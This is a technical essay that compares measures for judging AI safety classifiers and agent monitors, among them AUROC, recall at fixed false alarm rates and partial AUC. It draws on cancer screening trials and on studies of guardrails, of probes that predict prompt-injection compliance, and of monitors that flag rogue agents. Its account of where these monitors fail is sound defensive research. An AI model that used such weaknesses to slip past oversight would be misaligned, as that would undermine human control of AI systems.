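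NHS-Galleri is one of the few trials large enough to look for such an effect. Its main goal was to find an earlier sign of benefit, a fall in the number of cancers diagnosed at stage 3 or 4. Results reported in 2026 showed no difference between the groups, so the trial missed this goal.

The Galleri trial missed its primary endpoint even though screening detected 1,173 cancers in the group that took the test and 290 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. Someone who had seen only the test's false alarm rate and precision would probably have expected a better result.

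Other results from the trial are more encouraging. For 12 cancers that tend to grow quickly, the test group had 9% fewer stage 4 diagnoses than the control group in the first round, 22% fewer in the second and 26% fewer in the third. The test group also had more stage 3 diagnoses, especially in the first round. Some of these may be cancers that would otherwise have reached stage 4 before anyone found them. That would benefit patients but would not change the combined count. But these are secondary results from a trial that missed its main goal, and the researchers won't be able to look at deaths for a few years.

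The test group also had more cancers in total, 3,637 against 3,400. Some of the extra 237 may appear in the control group later, and others may be overdiagnosed. The ASCO Post notes that nobody yet knows how many of the cancers found by the test would have become a problem. Precision and sensitivity don't measure overdiagnosis, because both count an overdiagnosed cancer as a correct alarm.

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which reflects what screening missed. The trial did not measure deaths. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and Gommers and colleagues found that it met this standard.

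A guardrail that passes a benchmark is at the stage these screening tests had reached before their outcome trials. Its recall at a 1% false alarm rate measures the share of harmful requests it stops, but not how much harm that prevents, because a refused user may give up, find the answer in a textbook or ask another company's model.

### How far the comparison goes

Safety classifiers and cancer tests both look for something rare, and a false alarm from either takes up someone's time. Classifiers often have the harder task because what they look for is rarer. In the service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier with the blood test's error rates from NHS-Galleri would have a precision of 0.7% instead of 52%. To reach 52% with the same recall, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.003%, so an operator who copied the 0.5% budget from cancer screening would get much lower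 precision.

Fixing the threshold before the trial carries over better to AI safety classifiers. A developer who chooses a threshold after seeing the test results can hit any false alarm rate on that test, so the result is little evidence of the rate on new traffic. Pepe and colleagues' pass mark would work for a guardrail without changes.

People who write jailbreaks adapt them to get past a classifier, whereas tumours don't change in response to a screening test. A chatbot's traffic can also change with a new product or a new kind of user, while the population that comes for screening changes slowly from year to year. Screening conditions aren't perfectly stable, though. In the Scottish study, a software update on the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women that the AI product would have called back.

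Cancer researchers can also find most of the serious cases that screening missed, because a growing tumour eventually causes symptoms and the diagnosis goes into a registry. This is how MASAI could count its interval cancers. By contrast, the operator of a guardrail may never find out that it missed a request for help with a weapon.

Low sensitivity is easier to accept in a yearly blood test than in a guardrail. If this year's test misses a slow-growing cancer, next year's may find it in time. But when a guardrail blocks a request, the user can reword it and try again within a minute, and only one version needs to get through.

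## Whether the choice of measure changes which guardrail wins

If accuracy, AUROC and recall at 1% always put guardrails in the same order, a developer could use whichever was easiest to compute. The invented classifiers A and B showed that the order can change, but not how often it does with real models. Few researchers have tested this directly. The most detailed evidence comes from an Apple study of language models that classify text with and without written reasoning, and from an audit of probes that monitor AI agents. In two benchmarks from other fields, one of models that read heart traces and one of fault detectors, the measures mostly agreed.

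### The same models with and without reasoning

A language model can give its verdict on a prompt immediately or after writing out its reasoning. *Reasoning's Razor* compared the two modes using the same models and test items. For safety classification, it used nine models: five general-purpose ones, three built to reason, and Llama-3-8B, a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned on safety examples with written reasoning. Each model judged nine test sets of user prompts or model answers.

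To get a score, the researchers began the verdict for the model and read off the probabilities it gave to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. In the reasoning mode, they did this after the model had finished its reasoning. The fine-tuned classifier had these results, averaged over the test sets:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
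| Recall at 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |

A developer who chose by accuracy would turn reasoning on and, at a 1% false alarm budget, catch about a third as much harm as with reasoning off. AUROC would have led to the right choice. Accuracy was misleading partly because the study measured it at a default threshold of 0.5. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, the classifier without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.950 but an accuracy of 66.6%. Its scores separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but the default threshold was far too low.

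The study also tested ten models on hallucination detection, which meant checking whether the supplied documents support an answer. A false alarm here is a supported answer that the model flags as unsupported. The next table shows how many models did better on each measure with reasoning, again using averages over the test sets.

| Task | Models | Better accuracy with reasoning | Better AUROC with reasoning | Better recall at 1% with reasoning |
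|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Hallucination detection | 10 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to recall at a 1% false alarm rate in both tasks. AUROC is a good guide in safety classification, where it is higher with reasoning for only two models, and by no more than 0.003. Recall can still differ widely when AUROC is nearly tied. For Qwen2.5-32B, one of those two models, recall at the 1% rate was 24% with reasoning and 36% without.

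In hallucination detection, AUROC picks the wrong mode for seven of the ten models. Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned for this task, has an AUROC of 0.876 with reasoning and 0.843 without. Its recall at 1% is 35% with reasoning and 46% without. The two modes are almost level at a false alarm rate of 3%, and reasoning is ahead from 5% upwards. An operator who could tolerate 15% false alarms should therefore turn reasoning on, as AUROC suggests, and one with a 1% budget should not. (The result for the larger Lynx-70B is less certain. Nearly all its figures on one of the six test sets are identical to Lynx-8B's, which looks like a copying error.)

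### How errors reach the top of the ranking

The fine-tuned safety classifier gave many scores between 0.3 and 0.7 without reasoning, but with reasoning most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. To see how this happened, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and recorded the score. In one example, a general-purpose model's estimate of the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all false alarms, the score rose steadily as the reasoning went on.

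Recall falls with reasoning because some harmless items score as high as the most clearly harmful ones. Extreme scores alone would not lower recall, since pushing every score towards 0 or 1 without changing their order leaves the ROC curve the same. With reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier flagged 15% of harmless items at its default threshold. To meet a 1% budget, the threshold has to rise above the scores of nearly all these items. If many of them score 0.99, the threshold also rises above the scores of most harmful items.

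The steady rise in the averages is weaker evidence than it looks. The averages cover only false alarms, which are harmless items with a final score above 0.5, so they leave out the many harmless items whose scores fell out of this range during reasoning. Without reasoning, the general-purpose version of Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items at the default threshold. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added 63, leaving 453. Yet recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell slightly, from 31.8% to 29.5%. The remaining errors were hard to remove by raising the threshold.

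A reasoning model can therefore be a good second check, as in Anthropic's agent classifier, even if its scores are a poor basis for a strict threshold.

Reasoning could help even at the 1% budget when a model had a lower false alarm rate to begin with. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall at 1% of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers at its default threshold, or about 12 of 500. The 1% budget allows five, so a stricter threshold had to remove only seven of these false alarms. On OpenAI Moderation, the same model flagged 31.8% of harmless prompts by default, or about 368, and the budget allows 11. A low default rate does not guarantee that reasoning will help, however. Lynx-8B flagged only 4.2% of CovidQA's sound answers with reasoning, but its recall at 1% was still 11 points lower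 than without it.

Two remedies recovered some of the lost recall. One was to instruct the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the model still did better without reasoning. Averaging the scores from the two modes, with and without reasoning, raised its recall at 1% on CovidQA to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone.

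Averaging helped less in safety classification. For the five general-purpose models, its recall at a 1% false alarm rate ranged from 3 points below that of the mode without reasoning to 1 point above it. Its average accuracy was at most one percentage point below that of the better mode. An operator who wants one classifier for both strict and loose thresholds might accept this, although it requires running the model twice. An operator who only needs to meet a strict threshold gains almost nothing over leaving reasoning off.

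### How few harmless items decide the result

Recall at 1% depends on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless items, and some of these test sets have very few harmless items. *Reasoning's Razor* does not give the counts, but they can be calculated from its figures for accuracy, recall and false alarms. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) lists the same counts for ToxicChat and SafeRLHF. The last two columns give the fine-tuned classifier's recall at 1%.

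| Test set | Harmless items | False alarms allowed at 1% | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | 127 | 1 | 22.4% | 53.4% |
| HarmBench | 329 | 3 | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| XSTest | 368 | 3 | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 1,000 | 10 | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 | 11 | 19.0% | 42.1% |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 | 24 | 27.3% | 63.0% |

On AegisSafetyTest, recall depends on the second-highest score among the harmless prompts, so one mislabeled prompt could change it a great deal. On XSTest, a recall of zero means that four or more harmless answers scored at least as high as every harmful one.

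Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, because recall at a 1% false alarm rate was higher without reasoning on all nine test sets. On seven of them, the classifier caught less with reasoning at a 3% false alarm rate than without reasoning at 1%. On XSTest, it caught only 2.6% of harmful answers with reasoning even at 5%, when 18 false alarms were allowed. Misplaced thresholds are therefore also unlikely to explain the pattern, although with a small test set a nominal 1% might really be 2% or 3% on new items.

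ToxicChat is the most useful of these sets for an operator because it has the most harmless items in the table and, according to *WildGuard* (2024), its prompts are real requests that users sent to a public chatbot. The fine-tuned classifier was more accurate on ToxicChat with reasoning (92.6%) than without (86.7%), but its recall at a 1% false alarm rate was higher without reasoning.

The evidence is also limited because the models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The researchers kept the prompt templates fixed, so different instructions might have changed the results. They also set each threshold on the same items they used to measure recall, which no operator can do with future traffic.

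### Thresholds locked before the test

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited monitors under conditions closer to real use. Each threshold came from separate calibration data and stayed fixed during the test. The audit covered four prediction tasks:

- whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation
- whether a model is about to refuse a request
- whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, using the AgentDojo test environment
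- whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task, using ST-WebAgentBench

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used information visible in the text, a probe that read activations, and a combination of the two. Gao aimed to keep false alarms within a budget of 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. The table leaves out the browser task, for which no threshold could meet that standard.

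| Task | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Recall, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| | Probe | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
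| | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Hidden instructions | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| | Probe | 0.803 | 0.0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 0.0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |

The combined monitor for high-stakes prompts had an AUROC of 0.957 and the one for refusals had 0.935, but at a 5% false alarm budget they caught only 64% and 72% of positive cases, respectively. Before looking at these results, Gao had set a minimum of 80% recall at both budgets, so both monitors failed. The 80% minimum was a project rule, not an estimate of what any particular operator needs.

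Much of the shortfall came from strict thresholds. The task on high-stakes prompts had only 69 negative calibration prompts, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them. In the test, that threshold produced false alarms on 0.7% of the prompts that were not high-stakes. The 64% recall was therefore measured at a false alarm rate closer to 1% than to 5%.

The recall is also higher than the AUROC would suggest. If the scores for positive and negative examples followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.957 would mean a recall of about 48% at that false alarm rate. The same calculation for refusals gives 57%, compared with the 72% that the monitor achieved. These monitors did well at low false alarm rates, where an AUROC of 0.95 implies lower recall than readers might expect.

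AUROC also ranked the monitors fairly well within these two tasks. For high-stakes prompts, AUROC and recall at the 5% budget put the monitors in the same order, although the AUROCs differ by less than 0.02 while recall ranges from 38% to 64%. At the 10% budget, the text monitor caught slightly more than the probe but raised more than twice as many false alarms. For refusals, AUROC and recall give the same order at both budgets, apart from a tie. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that operators can't use AUROC to predict how much a monitor will catch than that choosing by AUROC leads them to the wrong monitor.

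### The monitor that caught none of 38 cases

The audit also tested a second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request. On hidden instructions it had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold locked for a 5% false alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 positive cases.

These two figures count different things. The AUROC treats each attempt by the agent separately, but a case consists of ten attempts at the same task, and the budget applies to cases. A harmless attempt uses up the budget if it sets off an alarm, and ten attempts give it ten chances. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a case is

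$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Keeping the false alarm rate per case at 5% requires a much higher threshold than one would expect from the AUROC per attempt. Gao left this probe out of the chart comparing AUROC with recall because the units differ.

The probe also raised no false alarms among the 75 harmless cases. Nearly every test case scored below its threshold, so a lower threshold might have caught some positive cases and still met the budget. With the 10% budget, it caught four of the 38 positive cases, again with no false alarms. With the 5% budget, the monitor would have been useless to an operator, but the result is weak evidence of its recall at an actual false alarm rate of 5%.

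In a later analysis, Gao recalculated the text monitor's results for shorter runs of attempts. At a 5% false alarm budget, its recall fell from 36% with one attempt per case to 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The one-attempt figure rests on only 14 positive cases, but the decline shows why a benchmark should define a false alarm in the same unit as the operator's budget.

The three main monitors for hidden instructions used thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 10%, but they flagged 18.7% to 20% of harmless cases in the test. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probe would produce so many false alarms by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The test cases therefore probably differed from the calibration cases in some way.

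For the browser task, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 such cases, even with the threshold set at the highest harmless score. For a 10% budget, it takes at least 29. The audit therefore set no threshold, so the monitors raised no alarms, and recording this as a 0% false alarm rate would have made them look perfect.

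Gao also trained a version of the refusal probe to optimise partial AUC for false alarm rates up to 10%, rather than the whole ROC curve. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with the 10% budget recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected the better probe for that budget. A version trained for the 5% budget failed, with recall falling from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had seen the test results before trying this method, so the success at 10% shows only that the choice of measure can change which probe ranks higher.

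The audit is also limited because the agent tasks each used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the four tasks are not a random sample of what monitors do. The test for hidden instructions had two fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao set in advance. In the refusal task, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Leaving them out barely changed the results. The combined AUROC was then 0.943, and recall at the 5% budget was 71%.

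### Benchmarks in which the measures agree

AUROC sometimes ranks models in the same order as a measure taken at a chosen threshold. In *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) compared eight models that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For each of 71 labels in the PTB-XL dataset, they set the threshold so that the model found 80% of positive cases. They then averaged specificity, the share of negative cases correctly labelled negative, across the labels. This average ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

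This is good evidence that AUROC can substitute for performance at a single threshold, but that threshold allowed many more false alarms than would be acceptable for most guardrails. The models' AUROCs on this dataset ranged from 0.889 to 0.949. If their scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, catching 80% of positive cases would mean false alarm rates of roughly 7% to 19%. Two models could keep the same order throughout that range and still switch order at false alarm rates below 1%. Averaging over 71 labels may also hide reversals on individual labels.

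F1 at the same thresholds ranked the models somewhat differently because it was averaged over labels with different base rates. For any one label, F1 and the false alarm rate must give the same order. With recall fixed at 80%, F1 depends only on precision, and the model with fewer false alarms always has higher precision at a given base rate. Al-Masud and colleagues give F1 less weight for a related reason, since the dataset doesn't reflect how common each condition is in the population.

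*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on faults in a simulated lunar lander, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine. For eight of nine kinds of fault, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the lowest false alarm rate when the threshold was set to catch 95% of faulty time steps. For the ninth, the detector with the highest AUROC raised false alarms on 88% of normal steps and the one with the lowest false alarm rate did so on 76%, too many for either to be useful.

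In four of the eight matches, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.997 and a false alarm rate below 1%, which leaves little room for disagreement. In the other four, catching 95% of faulty steps meant flagging 17% to 85% of normal ones. This tests the part of the ROC curve relevant to a cap on misses rather than a strict false alarm budget. The benchmark also used only one simulated environment, with 20 runs for each fault.

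The detectors ranked differently on how quickly they raised an alarm at their own thresholds. A detector that predicts the lander's next state had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. One that tracks patterns over time had an AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps. The slow detector used the highest score on held-out normal data as its threshold, while most of the others used a high percentile. The delays that Mittag and colleagues measured therefore depend on how strict each threshold was as well as how good each detector was. Only a test at equal false alarm rates would show which detector is faster.

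### A monitor that a sound measure should reject

Some monitors are bad enough that the choice of measure should hardly matter. For example, *StepShield* compared four monitors on 108 runs by rogue agents and 108 by harmless ones, and the fixed-pattern monitor flagged most runs in both groups.

| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 95% | 0.95 |
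| Patterns, then language model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 66% | 0.69 |
| Fixed patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 54% | 0.65 |
| Behavioural rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 50% | 0.32 |

The language model ranks first on every measure. Recall alone puts the pattern monitor second, ahead of the two-stage system, which makes far fewer false alarms. The pattern monitor's weakness is clearer from its accuracy of 54%, barely better than a coin toss on a balanced test. Its F1 score of 0.65 is harder to interpret, because a rule that flagged every agent would score 0.67. That score is also twice that of the behavioural rules, although neither method can tell rogue agents from harmless ones much better than chance.

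The pattern monitor's correct alarms were also poorly timed. On average, it raised them five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23% came within three steps after the violation began, about the same as the 24% expected from alarms at random steps. Many of the alarms counted as correct were false alarms that happened to fall on rogue agents.

The gap between the monitors is clear at a fixed false alarm rate. An operator could bring the pattern monitor down to a 1% false alarm rate by acting on one in 78 of its alarms, chosen at random, but its recall would then be 1.1%. The same crude method would give the language model a recall of 17%. Setting a threshold on the confidence scores it reports might do better, but the benchmark is too small to test whether it would, because a 1% budget allows only one false alarm across its 108 harmless runs.

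### When the rankings diverge

AUROC and recall at a fixed false alarm rate can rank two classifiers differently only if their ROC curves cross, as those of classifiers A and B do. The better choice then depends on whether the false alarm budget is below or above the crossing. For Lynx-8B with and without reasoning, the curves cross at a false alarm rate between 3% and 5%, so the mode with the higher AUROC is the wrong choice for a strict guardrail but the right one for a loose first stage.

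AUROC guarantees very little about the far left of the curve. Let $r$ be recall at a false alarm rate of α. To the left of α the curve is no higher than $r$, and to the right it is no higher than 1, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le \alpha r + (1-\alpha), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad r \ge 1-\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\alpha}$$

At a 1% false alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a recall of at least 50%, but with an AUROC of 0.99 or less, recall could be as low as zero. In *Reasoning's Razor*, no safety classifier had an average AUROC above 0.90.

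The worst case is a heavy tail, in which a few harmless items have extremely high scores. Suppose that 2% of harmless requests score higher than every harmful one, and the classifier separates the rest perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.98, but it catches no harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate and could catch all of them at 2%. Reasoning gave QwQ-32B's scores heavier tails for both safe and unsafe items. Its average recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 32% to 8%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.872 to 0.858.

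Coarse scores can reduce recall under a strict false alarm limit even when they rank items well. *Reasoning's Razor* also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These numbers ranked items much as the token probabilities did, with average rank correlations above 0.8. But without reasoning, average recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities. Stated confidence had zero recall on five of the nine test sets, including XSTest, where token probabilities caught 94.9% of the harmful answers.

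The likely reason is that the model states its confidence in only a few round numbers. If it gives 3% of harmless items its highest confidence, any threshold flags either all of that group or none of it, so the operator can't set a 1% false alarm rate. Reasoning raised average recall to 15.5% when the score came from stated confidence but lowered it to 16.8% when the score came from token probabilities, so the effect of reasoning also depends on how the tester obtains the score.

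Software can hide this problem by drawing a straight line between the operating points that a coarse score allows. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found this error in the public code for a test of guardrails that compare texts for similarity. For one very simple classifier, the code reported a false alarm rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5. Counting the flagged items directly gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%, with a recall of 99.7%. An operator with a 2% budget who relied on the reported rate would have rejected this classifier, even though it met the budget. Direct counting changed the false alarm rate in 19 of the 21 configurations.

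## Partial AUC as a measure and as a training target

Most of the area that AUROC measures lies at false alarm rates too high for any guardrail, while recall at a 1% false alarm rate describes only one threshold. Partial AUC is a compromise that averages recall over only the low false alarm rates, for instance from 0 to 5%. Developers can use it to compare finished classifiers, and some researchers also train classifiers to maximise it.

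### The area under part of the curve

Write $\text{ROC}(u)$ for a classifier's recall at a false alarm rate of $u$. Its partial AUC up to a limit β is

$$\text{pAUC}(\beta) = \int_0^{\beta} \text{ROC}(u)\,du$$

A perfect classifier has a partial AUC of β, so dividing by β gives the average recall over the range.

To estimate this average from test data, a tester takes the highest-scoring fraction β of the harmless items and pairs each of them with every harmful item. The estimate is the share of these pairs in which the harmful item scores higher. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2016) gives an example in which two scoring functions rank the same nine items, where rank 1 is the highest score.

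| Function | Ranks of the four harmful items | Ranks of the five harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1, 4, 5 and 6 | 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 |
| $f_2$ | 1, 2, 7 and 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 |

AUROC uses all 20 pairs. $f_1$ orders 14 of them correctly and $f_2$ orders 12, so their AUROCs are 0.70 and 0.60. Over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%, only the two highest-scoring harmless items count, which leaves eight pairs. $f_1$ orders two of these correctly and $f_2$ orders four, so $f_2$ has the larger partial AUC.

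In 1989 Donna McClish proposed a rescaling that makes partial AUC read like AUROC, with 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. Random scores give an area of $\beta^2/2$ up to β, so the rescaled value is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\text{pAUC}(\beta)-\beta^2/2}{\beta-\beta^2/2}\right)$$

The calculation for the invented classifiers A and B starts from the threshold of 1.645, which 5% of harmless scores exceed. Each harmless score $x$ above it contributes the share of harmful items that score higher than $x$. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density,

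$$\text{pAUC}_A = \int_{1.645}^{\infty}\varphi(x)\,\Phi(2-x)\,dx, \qquad \text{pAUC}_B = \int_{1.645}^{\infty}\varphi(x)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.6-x}{2}\right)dx$$

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| Partial AUC, 0 to 5% | 0.0240 | 0.0302 |
| Average recall, 0 to 5% | 48% | 60% |
| Partial AUC with McClish's rescaling | 0.733 | 0.797 |

Partial AUC ranks B above A, as does recall at 1%. The table also gives three numbers for the same area under A's curve, and researchers publish all three kinds under the same name. A's rescaled value of 0.733 can look respectable to someone used to AUROC, although A misses more than half of harmful items on average over this range.

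### Objections to averaging over a range

The choice of the limit β can change which classifier has the higher partial AUC. B's is higher for any limit up to about 23%, and A's is higher beyond that. But the two ROC curves cross at 8.1%, and A catches more harm at a false alarm budget of 15%. An operator with that budget who set β to 15% would still pick B, because B's large lead at the strictest thresholds outweighs its deficit at the threshold the operator would use.

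However, the range can be based on evidence. The KDD Cup 2008, a contest in detecting breast cancer on X-rays, scored entries over the range from 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms per image because surveys of radiologists had identified it as clinically relevant. Narasimhan and Agarwal convert this to a false alarm rate of about 1.3% to 2.0% per suspicious region. Designers of a guardrail benchmark could survey operators in the same way.

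Another objection is that partial AUC gives weight to thresholds nobody will use. If it covers false alarm rates from 0 to 5%, four-fifths of that range is over budget for an operator with a 1% limit. Lowering the upper end to 1% removes those thresholds but leaves ones that are stricter than necessary. Two-way partial AUC removes some of these by also requiring a minimum recall. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Double Block-Coordinate for Two-way Partial AUC Maximization* (2025) gives medical diagnosis as a use for it, since false alarms and misses are both harmful there.

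Partial AUC is also noisier than the full area because it leaves out most harmless items. In a test with 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful items, only 50 harmless ones count towards the range from 0 to 5%. In 95 of 100 such tests, A's measured average recall would be within about 8 percentage points of the true value. The margin was 11 points for recall at 1%, so averaging over a range reduces the noise. But it also shrinks the gap between A and B from 18 points to 12, so the two classifiers are no easier to tell apart.

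An operator who knows the false alarm budget can compare classifiers by their recall at that budget, so partial AUC adds little as a final measure. It is more useful to a benchmark publisher, whose readers have different budgets. Partial AUC is also useful in training, because a target that depends on a single threshold gives the model very little to learn from.

### When moving the threshold is enough

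Developers usually train classifiers to minimise log loss and choose a threshold afterwards. The log loss on an item is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If items like $x$ are harmful with probability $p$ and the model says $q$, the expected loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Expected log loss is smallest when $q=p$, so a model that minimised it perfectly would output the true probability of harm. This probability always rises with the likelihood ratio, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma the model would have the best possible recall at every false alarm rate. The developer would only need to move the threshold, and no special training could improve recall further.

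Real models fall short of this partly because they can't represent every pattern. Suppose a simple model can use only one of two features of a request.

| Feature | Harmful requests that have it | Harmless requests that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a known jailbreak | 30% | 0.1% |
| Mentions a weapon | 80% | 10% |

On training data that is half harmful, the average log loss is 0.42 with the weapon feature and 0.58 with the jailbreak feature, so training selects the weapon feature. To keep false alarms at 1%, the operator could then act on only one in ten of the requests that mention a weapon, and recall would be 8%. With the jailbreak feature, recall would be 31%. Changing the threshold can't close this gap, because the model never learned to detect jailbreaks.

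A model that could use both features would not need to rely on just one. It would catch 35% of harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate if the features are independent within each class. Changing the training data can also help. If only one training item in 10,000 is harmful, the jailbreak feature gives a lower log loss than the other feature, because false alarms on harmless items then make up more of the total loss.

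A shortage of data causes a similar problem. With 10,000 harmless training examples, only 100 are in the highest-scoring 1%, and a model can fit the other 9,900 well without ordering those 100 correctly. Training for the low range concentrates on those 100, but this leaves fewer examples to learn from. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization*, prove a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than in training. One term in this limit is proportional to $1/(\beta n)$, where $n$ is the number of harmless training examples and $\beta n$ is the number inside the range.

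Training for the low range can also help when the dataset is small. In Narasimhan and Agarwal's experiments on predicting which yeast proteins interact, it had the greatest advantage over training for the full AUROC when they used only a small part of the training data. Focusing training on the relevant part of the curve may matter more when data are scarce.

### How the algorithms find the hardest harmless items

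Partial AUC is hard to maximise because it counts correctly ordered pairs, and a small change to the model usually leaves the count the same, so a training algorithm gets no information about which direction is an improvement. Researchers solve this by replacing the count with a smooth or nearly smooth loss that grows as a harmless item's score approaches or passes a harmful one's.

The greater difficulty is that the set of highest-scoring harmless items changes during training, because as the scores of some items fall, others take their place. Sorting the scores is enough to find the set for a fixed model, but Jiang and colleagues describe selecting the items during optimisation as NP-hard, so researchers generally use approximations.

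**Structural SVM.** Narasimhan and Agarwal's method trains a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They prove that the partial AUC error up to β equals the largest full-AUROC error on any subset containing a share β of the harmless items. The worst subset is always the one with the highest scores. Training then becomes a repeated search for the worst case:

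1. Sort the harmless items by score and take the top share β.
2. Find the pairs in which a harmful item does not beat one of these by a set margin.
3. Add a constraint that penalises these errors, and solve for new weights.
4. Repeat until no new constraint is violated by more than a small tolerance.

For a range that starts at zero, the loss is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum. For a range such as 2% to 5%, the same loss would not be convex, because it would have to ignore the highest scores. The method then uses a convex approximation that keeps this guarantee but follows partial AUC less closely. It scores and sorts the whole training set in every round, and narrower ranges usually need more rounds.

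**Logistic push.** Gerke, Tyekucheva and colleagues (2016), in *Logistic push*, avoid selecting items at all. They use ordinary logistic regression but multiply the loss on every harmless item by a weight $w$:

$$\sum_{\text{harmful}}\log\!\left(1+e^{-f(x)}\right) + w\sum_{\text{harmless}}\log\!\left(1+e^{f(x)}\right)$$

The loss on a harmless item rises with its score $f(x)$, so a large weight $w$ on harmless items mainly lowers the highest scores among them. The developer tries several weights and keeps the one with the highest partial AUC on held-out data. If the model could represent the true likelihood ratio, the weight would subtract $\log w$ from every score and leave their order unchanged. The weight can therefore improve partial AUC only because the model is limited or data is short.

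Neural networks learn from small random batches, which makes the top scores hard to find. In a batch of 64 items, the top 1% is less than one item, and the highest score in a batch may be unremarkable in the full dataset. *When AUC meets DRO* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces **SOPA**, which stores a cut-off for each harmful training item. A harmless item affects the update only if its loss against that harmful item exceeds the cut-off. The cut-off rises if more than a share β of the harmless items in a batch exceed it, and falls if fewer do. Over many batches, it settles near the level that selects the hardest share β of harmless items in the whole training set. A smoother variant includes every harmless item but gives much more weight to those with high losses. It is easier to optimise but only approximates partial AUC, and it scored lower than the exact version on all three image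 datasets.

*Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2022) handles ranges that start above zero by writing the loss as a difference of two sums. For example, the losses ranked 6th to 50th add up to the sum of the top 50 minus the sum of the top 5. Each sum is manageable, but their difference is non-convex and has sharp corners, so the method smooths both sums and follows an approximate gradient. On chest X-rays, it took 3 to 10 seconds to pass the training result that the structural SVM reached in about 90 seconds.

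**Removing the pairs.** A batch with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items contains 10,000 pairs. Jiang and colleagues avoid comparing them one by one by using a squared loss, $(1-(s_1-s_0))^2$, where $s_1$ is a harmful item's score and $s_0$ a harmless one's. Its average over all pairs is

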